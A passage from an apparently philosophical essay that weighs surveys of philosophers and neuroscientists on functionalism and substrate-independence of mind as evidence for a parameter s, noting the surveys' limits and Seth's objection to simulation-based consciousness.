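Surveys of other experts do not support a figure as high as 90 per cent, although none measures *s* directly. In a 2020 survey cited by Caviola and Saad, 36 per cent of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, more than chose any other view. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,657 neuroscientists. About 35 per cent agreed that a human being is a set of functions that different physical substrates could implement, and only 22 per cent agreed that neuroscience will make it possible to transfer a person's mental activity to a synthetic device.

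These percentages are shares of people, so they shouldn't be used directly as values for *s*. A neuroscientist who disagreed with the statement about functions might still think it had a fair chance of being true. The survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues is also limited because only about 1 per cent of the researchers they emailed replied. Respondents accepted, on average, about two of the five competing theories of mind on offer, which suggests that many had no settled view. Still, the results make it hard to justify a value of *s* close to 1 by appealing to expert opinion.

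A working human emulation might raise *s* a little, because it would refute the view that brains do something no program can reproduce. It would not answer Seth's objection, which does not depend on how well the simulation behaves.
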